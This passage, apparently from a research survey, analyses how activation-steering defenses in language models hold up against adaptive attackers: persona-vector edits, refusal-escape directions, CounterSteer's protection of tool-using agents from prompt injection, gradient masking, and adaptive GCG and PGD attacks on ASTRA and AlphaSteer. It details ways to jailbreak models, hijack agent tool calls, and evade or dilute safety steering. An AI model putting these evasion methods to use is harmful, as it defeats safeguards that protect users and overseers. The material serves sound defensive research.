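Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, attacked fixed vectors with edits meant to preserve a question's meaning. Their experiments concern personas, not jailbreaks. A vector pushes the model toward the yes-or-no answer that fits a trait such as conscientiousness, and the attacker wants the opposite answer. With the vector v held constant, the attacker looks for an edited question x′ that solves

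minimize P(trait answer | x′, v), subject to similarity(x, x′) ≥ ε

The edits came from three existing attacks. One swaps in synonyms, one alters characters, and one uses a language model to replace words. The search stopped once the probability of the trait answer fell below 0.3.

The large drops in the headline results are weak evidence that the edits stopped the vector from working. On Qwen3 14B, for example, a difference-of-means vector for following religion gave the trait answer an average probability of 0.88, and the edits cut this to 0.23. But the unsteered model already gave that answer a probability of 0.81 on the original questions. The vector had added only 0.07, so most of the 0.65 drop can't be a loss of what steering contributed. The edits mainly changed what the model would have answered without steering, though the outcome may be just as bad for a defender.

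A second measure, the steering gain, better isolates the vector's effect. Le and Le define it as how much the vector changes the log-odds of the trait answer between the unsteered and steered models on the same question. In the linear case, the gain would be the same for every wording. On Qwen3 14B, the edits reduced the gain of the difference-of-means vector on 87% to 94% of questions, depending on the persona. For conscientiousness, the share of questions on which the vector pushed the answer in the intended direction fell from 90% to 41%.

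The effect was less clear on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the gain fell on 50% to 66% of questions. The gain would fall on about half if the edits changed it at random. Le and Le count any reduction, however small, so these percentages don't show how much strength the vector lost.

Bigelow and colleagues found that steering shifted the log-odds by a nearly constant amount, while here, with prompts chosen by an attacker, the amount depended heavily on wording. The two results are compatible because theirs describes averages over many prompts, and a vector that works reliably on average can still fail on the prompts an attacker selects.

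Building vectors from edited questions recovered some of the lost effect for two of the four steering methods, including difference of means. The attack rates should not be applied to refusal, though, because flipping one word of an answer is much easier than getting a model to write a detailed harmful reply.

### Refusal-escape directions

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, propose an explanation for why attackers can still jailbreak a model trained to refuse. They treat the prompt's embeddings as continuous and ask which small changes make an answer more likely without changing how harmful the request appears to the model.

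Let G be the gradient of an answer-versus-refusal signal with respect to the embeddings. It points along the input change that moves the model toward answering fastest. Let U be the set of input directions that alter the model's reading of the request as harmful. Removing the part of G that lies in U leaves the *refusal-escape direction*:

R = G − P_U(G)

where P_U(G) is the projection of G onto U. If R isn't zero, a small step along it moves the model toward answering, while its reading of the harm stays the same to a first approximation.

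Chen and colleagues trace R back through the model and split it exactly into contributions from normalization, attention, the feed-forward parts and the residual connections, plus a final term. The final term is the part of the answer-versus-refusal signal at the last layer that the model's representation of harm doesn't account for. To remove R completely, the attention and feed-forward parts would have to cancel the other contributions on all harmful inputs, but they must also produce good answers to benign prompts. The paper proves that one set of weights can't do both exactly if the two tasks require different functions. The proof relies on the fact that a smooth (analytic) function's values on one region determine its values on the whole connected space.

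The theorem concerns exact removal. A model with a tiny R would satisfy most defenders, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

The decomposition holds for any chain of differentiable steps, so it should also cover a steered model, although Chen and colleagues studied only unsteered ones. Adding a constant vector moves the activation farther into the region where the model refuses. It also changes how the later layers respond, but it doesn't in itself make R vanish. In terms of the linear case, the attacker has to move the activation farther but can still move it in the same directions.

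The experiments support the theory less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues took 100 pairs of refused prompts and successful jailbreaks for each combination of five models and five attacks. They inserted blank positions into each refused prompt to match its jailbreak's length, and found a sizable R. But they had defined U as the entire gradient at the original prompt, which makes R zero there. U has no component in the blank positions, so any influence through added tokens counts as escape by definition.

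Another of their observations doesn't depend on that choice. They moved in a straight line from the refused prompt's embeddings to the jailbreak's, checking the output along the way. In many cases the model gave a harmful answer within the first 5% of the path. The boundary between refusal and compliance can evidently be close to a refused prompt, at least for an attacker who can use embeddings that match no real text.

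### "The vector is fixed, so it is easy to beat"

For this argument to hold, the attacker must be able to get the vector, search against it, succeed with a limited reduction in the refusal score, achieve that reduction with text, and get a harmful answer as a result. A fixed vector mainly helps with the first two, because the attacker can copy the defense once and reuse the copy, and the gradients stay usable. But an input-scaled defense with a published, differentiable formula gives the attacker the same advantages, so a fixed vector isn't unusually exposed in this respect.

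Benign prompts limit the required reduction only if the defender protects all of them and they all receive the dose. When a defense steers only retrieved documents, ordinary documents limit the dose instead. If those documents lie far from the threshold, the defender can use a much larger dose than on users' questions.

It is less certain whether text can achieve the reduction. Mishra and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that a prompt could produce in the unsteered model. Prompts reach only separate points in a continuous space, and the added vector moves each activation to a point between them. This doesn't rule out a successful attack, because the attacker only needs a score at or below θ and doesn't have to cancel the vector exactly. The theorem doesn't establish how close a prompt can come.

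Their experiments do show that editing activations can work where a text attack fails. They tested a simple attack that fixes the first word of the reply, and counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The attack worked on 93% of harmful prompts with Llama 3 8B, but on none with a version trained to withstand perturbed activations. Subtracting the refusal direction still worked 91% of the time on that version. A stronger text attack might narrow the gap, but a defender can't safely assume that a prompt can do everything an activation edit can.

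The last claim, that a low refusal score leads to a harmful answer, has the weakest support. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) replaced GCG's usual loss with the size of the refusal component. They trained one suffix per objective on Llama 2 7B and tested each one on new harmful requests. The last two columns give the share of replies that each automated judge rated harmful.

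| Method | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Bring the score to zero at one layer and token | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Push the score below zero at one layer and token | 81% | 3% | 3% |
| Bring the score to zero at all layers and tokens | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Ablation of the refusal direction | 98% | 54% | 62% |

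Pushing the score below zero is the objective closest to overpowering an added vector. It removed the refusal phrases from most replies, but very few replies were harmful. Ablation did much better, so removing the refusal component from this model's activations is often enough to get a harmful reply. The suffixes may have lowered the component too little, or they may have disrupted the model's understanding of the request. A larger search might also do better, since Cakar and colleagues ran only 200 steps and used the same suffix for every request. Derya and Sunar's similar objective can also produce suffixes that suppress refusal, but it too rewards only the drop in refusal, whether or not the answer is harmful.

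An attacker can search for prompts that make the steered model give a harmful answer, without targeting the refusal score. The search can find prompts that overpower the vector, go around it or dilute its effect, whichever works best on a given request. A failed attempt to cancel the vector therefore doesn't show that the steered model is safe.

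## One always-on vector tested against attackers who know more and more

CounterSteer has had the most detailed adaptive testing of any fixed-vector defense so far. Russinovich built it to protect agents (models that call tools on a user's behalf) from prompt injection. The user is honest, and the attacker controls only the text that the tools return. In a *tool hijack*, that text gets the agent to make a call the user never asked for, such as sending an email to the attacker. In *parameter manipulation*, the agent makes the call the user wanted but fills in a value the attacker supplied.

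### The edit and its cost

Russinovich found the steering vector by running a model on many versions of the same episode, varying how an embedded instruction was presented, including its claimed authority. The mean activation where the model followed the instruction, minus the mean where it resisted, gave a direction d that points toward treating text as something to obey. A candidate direction also had to pass a causal test, in which subtracting it made the model follow injections less often and adding it made the model follow them more often. For gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-parameter open-weight model from OpenAI, the final vector also includes a small component that separates user text from tool output.

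The defense subtracts this vector and then restores the activation's original length:

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here d has length one, σ is the standard deviation of the fitting activations along d, and α is the dose, 8.06 on gpt-oss-20b. The edit rotates the activation without changing its length. The defense applies the edit at layers 12, 16 and 20 to every token of every tool result while the model processes the prompt. It doesn't edit the user's request or the tokens the model generates. There is no gate, and an input without tool results produces exactly the same output as without the defense.

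An agent that stops acting can't be hijacked, so Russinovich rejected any setting that made the agent fail to act more often than usual. The main test of whether the agent could still do ordinary tasks used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office work. With the defense on, gpt-oss-20b completed 94.4% as many ordinary tasks as without it, while the success rate of the benchmark's standard injections fell from 47.5% to 7.9%. All 14 injections that still worked were in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow instructions it found in a file, which CounterSteer doesn't try to prevent.

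The 94.4% figure includes a correction for unusual space characters, which the model often writes and the benchmark's checker doesn't recognize. Without the correction, the figure is 85.2%. Steering also hurt performance more when the model had to reason about the steered text itself. With exam questions placed inside tool results, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 70.2% on multiple-choice questions but stayed at 91.2% on arithmetic problems. Two random vectors of the same size did at least as much damage to ordinary AgentDojo tasks, so much of the damage probably comes from disturbing the activations, whatever the direction.

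### Eight tests on one model

The table lists the attacks on gpt-oss-20b, roughly in order of how much the attacker knew.

| Attack | What the attacker used | Success without defense | Success with CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of human-written attacks | Nothing about this defense | 128 of 2,052 | 0 of 2,052 |
| Iterative rewriting | Whether each attempt worked | 67.3% | 17.5% |
| Search over 24 wordings, tool hijack | The defended agent's outputs | not run | 3 of 18 |
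| Search over 24 wordings, parameter manipulation | The defended agent's outputs | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
| GCG on the undefended model | The model's weights | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| GCG on a rebuilt copy | Weights, method and fitting samples | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| GCG on the deployed defense | The exact vector and dose | 22 of 52 | 2 of 52 |
| Norm inflation, tool hijack | How the edit works | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

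Attackers who knew more did not succeed more often. The most successful attack only tried different wordings and needed no access to the model's internals. An attacker with the exact vector could run the same search, so a fully informed attacker could achieve at least 13 of 18 in that test. GCG's low numbers are mostly due to the limits of GCG rather than the strength of the defense.

### Old attacks and automated rewriting

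The replayed attacks come from a public contest described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), in which 839 people made 461,640 attempts to trick an email assistant into sending a message. They knew which defenses were in place. Teams that eventually beat a text classifier made an average of 89 submissions before their first success. The average was 159 for teams that beat TaskTracker, a linear probe that reads activations, and 506 for teams that beat a language-model judge.

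Russinovich replayed the 2,018 distinct texts that had fully succeeded, a few of them at more than one level of the contest. None worked against CounterSteer, but this is a static test because the contestants had been attacking other models with other defenses. The undefended gpt-oss-20b resisted 94% of the replayed episodes, so only the other 128 show whether CounterSteer stops attacks that would otherwise succeed. Part of that resistance came from warnings about injections in the contest's prompts. In a sample of 256 episodes, removing the warnings raised the undefended success rate from 7.0% to 25.4%. At least 90% of the successes against the undefended model used forged conversation markup to pass off the attacker's text as a message from someone with authority, and the vector was built to suppress this kind of confusion.

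The rewriting attack in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of adaptation. As in the automated search of Nasr and colleagues, a language model repeatedly rewrites the best attempts, here after reasoning about why some worked and others failed. The attacker sees no weights and isn't told which defense is running. But the search scores every attempt on the defended agent, so it adapts to the defense anyway.

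After six rounds, this attacker succeeded 67.3% of the time against undefended gpt-oss-20b and 17.5% of the time against CounterSteer. On Qwen3-30B, the rate fell from 73.0% to 18.8%. Protection was weaker on Llama 3.1 8B, where the rate fell only from 37.7% to 30.7%. PIGuard, a text detector, held the attacker to 16.6% on gpt-oss-20b, but the agent then completed only 58.2% as many ordinary tasks.

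The starting injections already succeeded against CounterSteer 14.7% of the time, and six rounds of optimization added 2.8 percentage points. The attack succeeded most often in banking, at 45.8%. The winning injection there was a fake item on a bill the user had asked the agent to pay. It contained no instruction, so a vector that makes text seem less like an instruction had little to remove. Ma and colleagues found the same weakness in detectors. On another model, PIGuard let through 17.3% of attacks when the user had spelled out the task, but 54.2% when the user had left the choice of action to the retrieved text.

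### What zero successes in twelve can show

The attacker rebuilt the defense by rerunning the published recipe, which produced a nearly identical vector, and then used GCG to optimize suffixes through the steered copy. Five of the 12 suffixes worked on the undefended model, but none worked on the deployed defense.

How much can 12 cases show? The usual error bar, based on the normal approximation, has zero width when there are no successes, which would imply certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests instead. With no successes in n trials, the 95% Wilson interval runs from zero to

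z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

For n = 12 this is 3.84/15.84, so the true success rate could be as high as 24.2%. It would take 73 trials without a success to lower the upper limit to 5%. The comparison with the undefended model is also less decisive than it looks. Five suffixes had different outcomes on the two models, and all five differences favored the defense. But if the defense had no effect, five differences would still all favor the same model about 6% of the time.

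The suffixes also failed on the attacker's own copy, where the search had full gradients. The attack therefore failed because GCG couldn't beat even the version of the defense it was optimizing against, not because the attacker lacked the exact vector.

When the attacker had the exact vector and dose, 500 steps of GCG produced 2 successes in 52 cases. The Wilson interval is 1.1% to 13.0%, which overlaps almost entirely with the interval for the rebuilt copy. An ordinary injection without a suffix succeeded in one other case, so the gradient search gained very little. On the undefended model, the same suffixes succeeded in 22 cases and the ordinary injection in 26. The search may have been weak, or suffixes tuned to the steered model may not transfer to the unsteered one. At least one suffix fits the second explanation, because it worked only with the defense on. Russinovich doesn't treat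 the undefended result as evidence that the attack was strong.

### Making the activation longer

The attack most specific to CounterSteer's design is meant to weaken the vector's effect by lengthening the activation. Subtracting a vector that is perpendicular to the activation and half as long turns the activation by 26.6 degrees. Making the activation 1.25 times as long reduces the turn to 21.8 degrees, the same as dividing the dose by 1.25.

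That would be enough for some attacks. When Russinovich reduced the dose by this factor, parameter manipulation through web pages rose from 9.6% to 59.6% of 52 cases. But the attacker would have to lengthen the injected instruction's activations using text alone. Russinovich tried 14 ways, including runs of digits, changes in capitalization and filler made of tokens with unusually long activations. The best made the instruction's activations only 1.006 times as long. Some filler tokens' own activations were up to 1.17 times as long, but this didn't spread to the instruction. Adding hyphens or alternating capitals shortened the instruction's activations by 4% to 9%, which made the steering stronger. None of the changes raised the attacker's success rate, which stayed at 0 of 24 for tool hijack and 3 of 24 for parameter manipulation.

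This is good evidence that simple changes to the text can't dilute the vector much on this model, though the 14 constructions did not include a gradient search for longer activations, which might do better. The test also showed a thin safety margin against parameter manipulation, where protection falls steeply as the dose is lowered. A defender who chose the dose using AgentDojo's standard injections would not have noticed this, because lowering the dose from 8.06 to 6.7 raised the success rate of those injections only from 8.5% to 10.7%.

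### Why mild wording won

For the black-box search, Russinovich combined six levels of claimed authority with four voices to get 24 wordings for each type of attack. The search succeeded on a case if any wording worked on the defended agent. It succeeded on 3 of 18 tool-hijack cases, with 0.7% of individual attempts working, and on 13 of 18 parameter-manipulation cases, with 30.3% of attempts working. On the undefended model, 70.8% of parameter-manipulation attempts worked. Bland corrections of a value worked on half the cases, as did the best impersonation of an authority.

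These counts include any case where the attacker's text altered the targeted value. The agent delivered the attacker's exact text in only 1 of the 18 parameter cases with the defense, and in only 3 of 18 without it. Exact text matters for payments, because money sent to a slightly wrong account number doesn't reach the attacker, but a false statement still misleads when it is slightly reworded.

The way the vector was fitted partly explains this. Its training contrasts varied the authority that an instruction claimed, so the vector captures authority well. Steering cut the success of attacks that claimed authority by 65% to 79%, but that of a bare instruction by only 34%. The defense works by making a command seem less like a command, so it has less effect on a polite note that a value needs correcting, which hardly seems like a command even without steering.

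Where the model makes its decision also matters. Russinovich trained linear probes to predict whether the agent would adopt the attacker's value. With the style of wording held constant, probes on the injected text did little better than chance (AUROC 0.527), and probes at the end of the prompt did no better. At the point where the model wrote the value, the AUROC rose to between 0.824 and 0.903. The model usually quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning and then adopted it, typically about 1,300 characters into its output. CounterSteer doesn't edit any of those output tokens.

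The prompt can still influence the decision despite the probe results. In the main test on web pages, steering only the prompt cut parameter manipulation from 96.2% to 13.5%. Plausibly, the vector removes the effect of authoritative wording, and a linear probe finds no other sign of the decision in the prompt once the wording is held constant. A nonlinear probe might find such a sign.

Extending the steering to the generated tokens didn't work. At the largest dose that left the agent functioning, parameter manipulation succeeded in 4 of 65 cases, compared with 5 of 65 before, and the wording search still succeeded in 11 of 18. The probe's direction apparently reflects a decision the model has already made. Only SecAlign, which fine-tunes the model to ignore injected instructions, closed the gap. It held the wording search to 1 of 18, but its training data had included the same families of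 wording.

### What 24 tries do to a success rate

An attacker who can keep trying cares less about the success rate per attempt than about the chance that at least one attempt works. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, that chance after k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With k = 24:

| Attack | Success per attempt | Formula's prediction | Cases cracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool hijack | 0.007 | 15.5% | 3 of 18 (16.7%) |
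| Parameter manipulation | 0.303 | 99.98% | 13 of 18 (72.2%) |

For tool hijack, the prediction is close to the result. Even at a success rate of 0.7%, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 99 independent attempts, and contestants in *LLMail-Inject* often made more than that.

For parameter manipulation, the formula predicts that the search should succeed on practically every case, but it failed on five. The formula assumes that every case has the average success rate. The search succeeded in about 131 of 432 attempts, but all of those successes were in 13 cases, with roughly 10 of 24 wordings working in each. Extra attempts add nothing once a case has been broken or if no wording can break it, so the formula overstates the effect of repeated tries when some cases are harder than others. The tool-hijack result fits the formula only because its three successes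 happened to fall on three different cases, and three successes are too few to show whether some cases were harder.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single rate with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for rates between 0 and 1. The share of cases still uncracked after N attempts then shrinks roughly as N^(−a), where a smaller exponent a means more cases are very hard to crack. Using 100 attempts per request, the paper's best method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

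A Beta distribution with parameters 0.32 and 0.74 roughly reproduces both CounterSteer figures: an average success rate of 30% per try, and 72% of cases cracked after 24 tries. It would predict about 86% after 240. Two figures aren't enough to show that this curve is right, and the five surviving cases may be immune or may just need more tries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that such curves arise because the failure rate on any one problem falls exponentially with more attempts, while the average over problems of unequal difficulty falls much more slowly. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues for a different distribution and finds that jailbreak success doesn't follow a clean power law, so long extrapolations are risky.

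All of these calculations also assume that each attempt is different. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experiment that made a hundred attempts per request using the same prompt with the model's randomness switched off, so they were close to one attempt repeated. CounterSteer's agent also ran without deliberate randomness. An attacker who wanted 240 useful attempts would need about 240 wordings, and the later ones might resemble the first 24.

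### What the tests left out

Russinovich names several attacks that nobody has run. The most important is a search for text whose activations have a low component along d but which the agent still obeys. Such text would bypass the vector directly. The success of bland wordings suggests that it may exist for parameter manipulation, but those wordings came from a fixed list, not from a search for such text.

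The gradient attacks on parameter manipulation provide almost no evidence about robustness, because an attack that can't find its target would produce the same result against a weak defense. The first version used GCG to try to make the agent produce the manipulated call immediately. But in all 306 real compromises that Russinovich examined, the agent had reasoned first, so the search targeted something the model doesn't do. The second version placed the call after the model's usual reasoning, but the search stalled in 51 of 52 cases. Each version had one apparent success in 52, and neither was due to the gradient search.

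It is also unclear whether steering stops relay attacks, which get the model to repeat the malicious instruction in its own output. Attempts to carry the instruction from one turn of a conversation to the next failed even without steering. Within a single turn, relay attacks succeeded in 3 of 24 cases without steering and in none with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model quoted the injected instruction in its reasoning in 7 of 24 cases without steering and in none with it, so steering may interrupt some relays at the first step.

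### What carries over to jailbreaks

Some of these lessons should also apply to refusal vectors. A search over ordinary wording can find a gap that gradient search misses, so a jailbreak defense tested only against GCG suffixes may be much weaker than it appears. The tests also give some evidence that an attacker who knows a fixed vector won't necessarily find a working attack, although a stronger search might find one.

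The success rates themselves don't carry over to jailbreaks. CounterSteer's steering strength only has to be safe for ordinary documents, while a refusal vector acts on the same tokens that carry legitimate requests. A jailbreaker also writes the whole prompt, while an injected instruction has to compete with the honest user's request. *Activation Steering for Tool-Poisoning Defense in Language-Model Agents*, which steers Qwen3-8B against malicious tool descriptions, reports that a fixed vector often worked by making the attack less salient, not just by causing more refusals. An agent can ignore injected text and continue with the user's task, but in a jailbreak the harmful request is the task, so the model has to recognize it and refuse.

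## Clamps, thresholds and projections that hide the gradient

A gradient search can fail against a defense because no attack exists or because the search couldn't find one. Adding a fixed vector doesn't particularly hinder the search, because the vector is a constant and leaves the gradient usable. Gated and input-scaled defenses put thresholds, clamps and projections between the prompt and the reply, and some of these operations can leave little usable gradient. A low attack success rate may then mostly reflect the search's failure to find attacks that exist.

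### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Researchers call this problem gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper on image classifiers, uses an older definition, under which a defense masks its gradients if it "does not have useful gradients" for constructing attacks. The attacks still exist, and an attacker can find them by searching in another way. The paper examined nine defenses from one conference, all of which had been presented as able to withstand a white-box attacker. Seven relied on masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

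Randomness can mask a gradient because each computed gradient reflects only one random draw. Very long computations can also mask it by making it vanish or explode during backpropagation. In steering defenses, the more likely cause is an operation whose gradient is missing or wrong.

*Obfuscated Gradients* lists five warning signs. Several involve the attacker's budget, ε, which for images is the most the attacker may change any pixel.

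- Raising the budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't reach 100%.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- A single gradient step does better than many small ones.
- Random sampling finds attacks that the gradient search missed.

In each case an attacker with more power does no better than one with less, or falls short of a result that should be certain. The paper warns that these signs may not fit every case of masking, and they need some care outside image classification. An attacker with an unlimited budget can always fool an image classifier by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, but there may be no image or text that makes a steered language model give a harmful answer. An unlimited attack that succeeds less than 100% of the time is therefore weaker evidence of masking in a language model. A black-box attack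 that beats GCG is also ambiguous evidence, because GCG only appends a suffix while the black-box attacker may rewrite the whole prompt. The comparison between budgets carries over best, because every input allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so the best attack against an unchanged defense can't get worse as the budget grows.

### What each operation does to the gradient

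Let h be the activation before the defense edits it, and h′ the edited activation that the later layers receive. Let g be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to h′. Backpropagation uses the derivative of the defense's formula to convert g into the gradient with respect to h, then continues back to the prompt.

| Operation | Edited activation h′ | Gradient with respect to h |
|---|---|---|
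| Fixed addition | h + αr | g |
| Hard gate, open or closed | h + f(s)αr | g |
| Clamp, active | h − αc(h)v̂ | g − α(v̂·g)∇c |
| Clamp, inactive | h | g |
| Projection | h − (r̂·h)r̂ | g − (r̂·g)r̂ |

In the clamp rows, c(h) is a score that sets the dose, v̂ is a steering vector of length one, and ∇c is the direction in which the score rises fastest. The clamp replaces the score with max(c(h), 0), so the defense does nothing when the score is negative.

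A hard gate hides the most gradient information. The function f(s) jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its slope is zero and the gate's score drops out of the gradient. Suppose a gate opens above 0.50, a prompt scores 0.52, and the attacker's loss is 3 with the steering on and 1 with it off. Lowering the score by 0.03 would turn the steering off and cut the loss by 2, but the gradient only shows how to counteract the steering vector at full strength.

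How much a hidden gradient matters depends on how the attack searches. GCG tests candidate tokens on the real model, including the gate, so if one happens to close the gate, the loss falls sharply and GCG keeps that token. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual attack on images, moves every pixel a small step along the gradient, trims the result to stay within the budget, and repeats, without testing alternatives at each step.

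A clamp is less of an obstacle. The dose is flat only where the score is negative, and there the model is undefended, so the attacker doesn't need a gradient to turn the defense off. Where the score is positive, the extra term in the table shows which changes to the activation would reduce the dose. An upper limit on the dose hinders the attacker's search more. Once the dose reaches the limit, it stays constant at full strength, and the gradient no longer shows that lowering the score far enough would weaken the steering.

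A projection removes one component of the gradient. If the gradient g is (3, 4) and the removed direction r̂ is (1, 0), the projected gradient is (0, 4). The zero is the true gradient for that component, because the later layers no longer receive that part of the activation and changing it at that point has no effect. In a model with 4,096-entry activations, the search still has 4,095 directions left.

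### Getting a usable signal back

The standard way to attack a threshold is to run the defended model unchanged on the forward pass, but replace the step function with a smooth curve from 0 to 1 during backpropagation. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the search may need more steps, but it points toward closing the gate. *Obfuscated Gradients* found that also using the smooth curve on the forward pass made attacks many times less effective or useless, because the attacker was then optimizing against a different model from the one deployed.

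The attacker can also leave the threshold out of the gradient and minimize the gate's score as a separate term in the loss. Derya and Sunar did this against JBShield's thresholds. It works whenever the score is smooth, as it is for most gates, which compute it from a dot product or a cosine. If the defense draws its dose at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws.

A white-box attacker can apply any of these remedies without difficulty, so a defender can't rely on a hard threshold to stop one. The defender's own adaptive test may still have left these remedies out.

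### ASTRA on three image models

ASTRA is the input-scaled defense that Wang and colleagues built for models that take both images and text. To find its steering vector, they used PGD to make 16 adversarial images, then repeatedly masked random parts of each image to learn which parts did most to make the model agree to a harmful request. The vector v is the average activation with those parts visible minus the average with them masked. The defense then edits one layer:

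h′ = h − α · max(cos(h − h₀, v)·‖h‖, 0) · v̂

Here h₀ is the average activation over the model's descriptions of 21 ordinary images. Subtracting it matters because activations for different inputs tend to cluster far from zero, which makes the angles between them nearly equal. If an activation doesn't point toward v from h₀, the clamp sets the dose to zero.

The published dose can reverse an activation's component along v̂. Without h₀, the score is just that component, and the edit multiplies it by 1 − α when it is positive. An α of 1 would give ordinary ablation, but Wang and colleagues used 7 for jailbreaks on two of their three models, which turns a component of 2 into −12. Restoring h₀ should make the reversal stronger, because it scales the score up when activations lie far from zero. An attack image made on an undefended model probably raises the component along v̂, since v came from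 such images, and the defense converts that into a large push the other way. An attacker who differentiates through the defense gets a gradient with the sign reversed and can learn to lower the component instead, until it reaches zero and the steering stops.

In the adaptive test, the attacker knew the model, the vector, h₀ and α, and used PGD to make 30 images against the defended model. The test randomly paired each of 110 harmful requests with one of these images, and a HarmBench classifier judged the replies. The ranges below cover four image budgets, from 16/255 to unlimited. The last column uses the averages over those budgets.

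| Model | Undefended | ASTRA, static attack | ASTRA, adaptive attack | Share of the static reduction that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 67–76% | 5–18% | 58–69% | 16% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 52–56% | 5–14% | 30–35% | 50% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45–54% | 9–15% | 14–25% | 81% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ASTRA still gives robust protection in most cases. That is fair for MiniGPT-4 but overstates the protection for Qwen2-VL, where adaptive images with an unlimited budget worked on 76 of the 110 requests, compared with 84 when the model had no defense.

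The Qwen2-VL result also shows that the clamp doesn't stop PGD. The paper doesn't say how the attack handled the clamp, but an attack that ignored the defense would have produced rates close to the static ones. The clamp alone can't explain why MiniGPT-4 held up better, since the formula is the same on all three models. The adaptive attack on MiniGPT-4 may have been weaker. Its steps were four times as large as on the other models, and large steps could make a search bounce back and forth where the gradient is steep and reverses at the clamp. MiniGPT-4 also answered 24.55% of the requests when given an ordinary image and no defense, so the adaptive images did no better against ASTRA than an ordinary image did against the undefended model. It's hard to know how much the optimization achieved without the rate for ordinary images *with* ASTRA.

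This test left out options that a stronger attacker would have. Wang and colleagues optimized each image over hundreds of requests and then tested it on others, while a real attacker could optimize a new image for a single request. An attacker could also target the first word of the reply. The model predicts that word from the last token of the prompt, and ASTRA edits only the tokens the model generates, so ASTRA can't stop an image from making the first word agreeable.

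### Toxicity that falls as the budget grows

In a second test, the attacker tried to make the models continue text in a toxic way, and a classifier scored the continuations. The adaptive results on Qwen2-VL move in the wrong direction:

| Image budget | Undefended | ASTRA, static attack | ASTRA, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 50.50% | 15.52% | 24.56% |
| 32/255 | 51.62% | 5.45% | 24.21% |
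| 64/255 | 55.59% | 2.39% | 9.27% |
| Unlimited | 53.43% | 0.07% | 11.60% |

An attacker with a budget of 64/255 could have submitted the images made for 16/255. If the defense was the same in every row, the drop from about 24% to 9% means the search missed attacks within its budget, which is one of the warning signs.

But the defense may have changed between rows. In the static tests, Wang and colleagues kept α at 7 but built a separate steering vector for each budget from images made with that budget. Vectors built from heavily altered images may describe the attack better, which would explain why static toxicity also falls as the budget grows. They don't say which vectors the adaptive test used. The search also optimized the likelihood of 66 toxic sentences rather than the toxicity score, and a larger budget may have let it fit those sentences closely while doing less for other prompts.

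Running the 16/255 images against the defense used for the 64/255 row would show which explanation is right. If those images still produced about 24% toxicity, the problem was the search at 64/255. If they produced 9% or less, the second vector was probably better.

The other results show fewer signs of masking. Adaptive jailbreak success on Qwen2-VL stayed level and then rose as the attack budget grew, and toxicity on LLaVA-v1.5 rose from 60% to 68%. Attacks that need no gradient didn't beat the adaptive ones. Images with the harmful request written into them succeeded at most 40% of the time on Qwen2-VL with ASTRA, 25% on LLaVA-v1.5 and 11% on MiniGPT-4, although these attacks used different requests from the adaptive ones. The evidence for masking in ASTRA is weak, and any masking on Qwen2-VL hardly matters because the adaptive attack succeeded anyway.

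### AlphaSteer is a probe in disguise

Thresholds can also fail on harmless prompts. When Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, tested the gated steering of Lee and colleagues, all three models scored zero on two sets of math problems, because the gate mistook the problems for harmful requests. AlphaSteer replaces the gate with a learned matrix Δ:

h′ = h + λΔh

Δh should be close to zero for benign prompts and close to a refusal vector r for malicious ones. Sheng and colleagues keep it near zero for benign prompts by restricting Δ to the null space of benign activations, meaning the directions in which benign activations have no component. With about 14,000 benign prompts and 4,096 dimensions, there may be no such direction, so in practice they use the 60% of directions in which benign activations are smallest. They bring Δh close to r for malicious prompts by fitting Δ by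 regression on 2,000 of them.

The result is simpler than it looks. The regression has the same target, r, for every malicious prompt, so its solution can only produce multiples of r. The matrix reduces to one vector w that sets the dose:

h′ = h + λ(w·h)r

The vector w is a linear probe that scores near 0 on benign prompts and near 1 on malicious ones. AlphaSteer is therefore a form of input-scaled steering in which a probe's score sets the dose, with no threshold and no clamp. The gradient with respect to h is

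g + λ(r·g)w

If moving toward refusal raises the attacker's loss, then r·g is positive, and a search that follows the gradient downhill will lower the probe's score. Ordinary backpropagation therefore supplies the signal that a hard gate hides. The missing clamp could also help the attacker, because if a prompt pushes w·h below zero, the formula subtracts r and the defense steers the model away from refusal. Sheng and colleagues don't report whether any prompt can do this.

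### A higher loss after 200 steps

Sheng and colleagues ran GCG for 200 steps on Llama 3.1 8B with full access to the defense. Defense success is the share of attacks the model rejected, as judged by GPT-4o. The static column comes from their main experiment with ready-made GCG prompts.

| System | Defense success, static GCG | Defense success, adaptive GCG | Final GCG loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 58% | 57.5% | 1.28 |
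| Fixed refusal vector | 100% | 79.5% | 1.55 |
| AlphaSteer | 97% | 95.5% | 1.78 |

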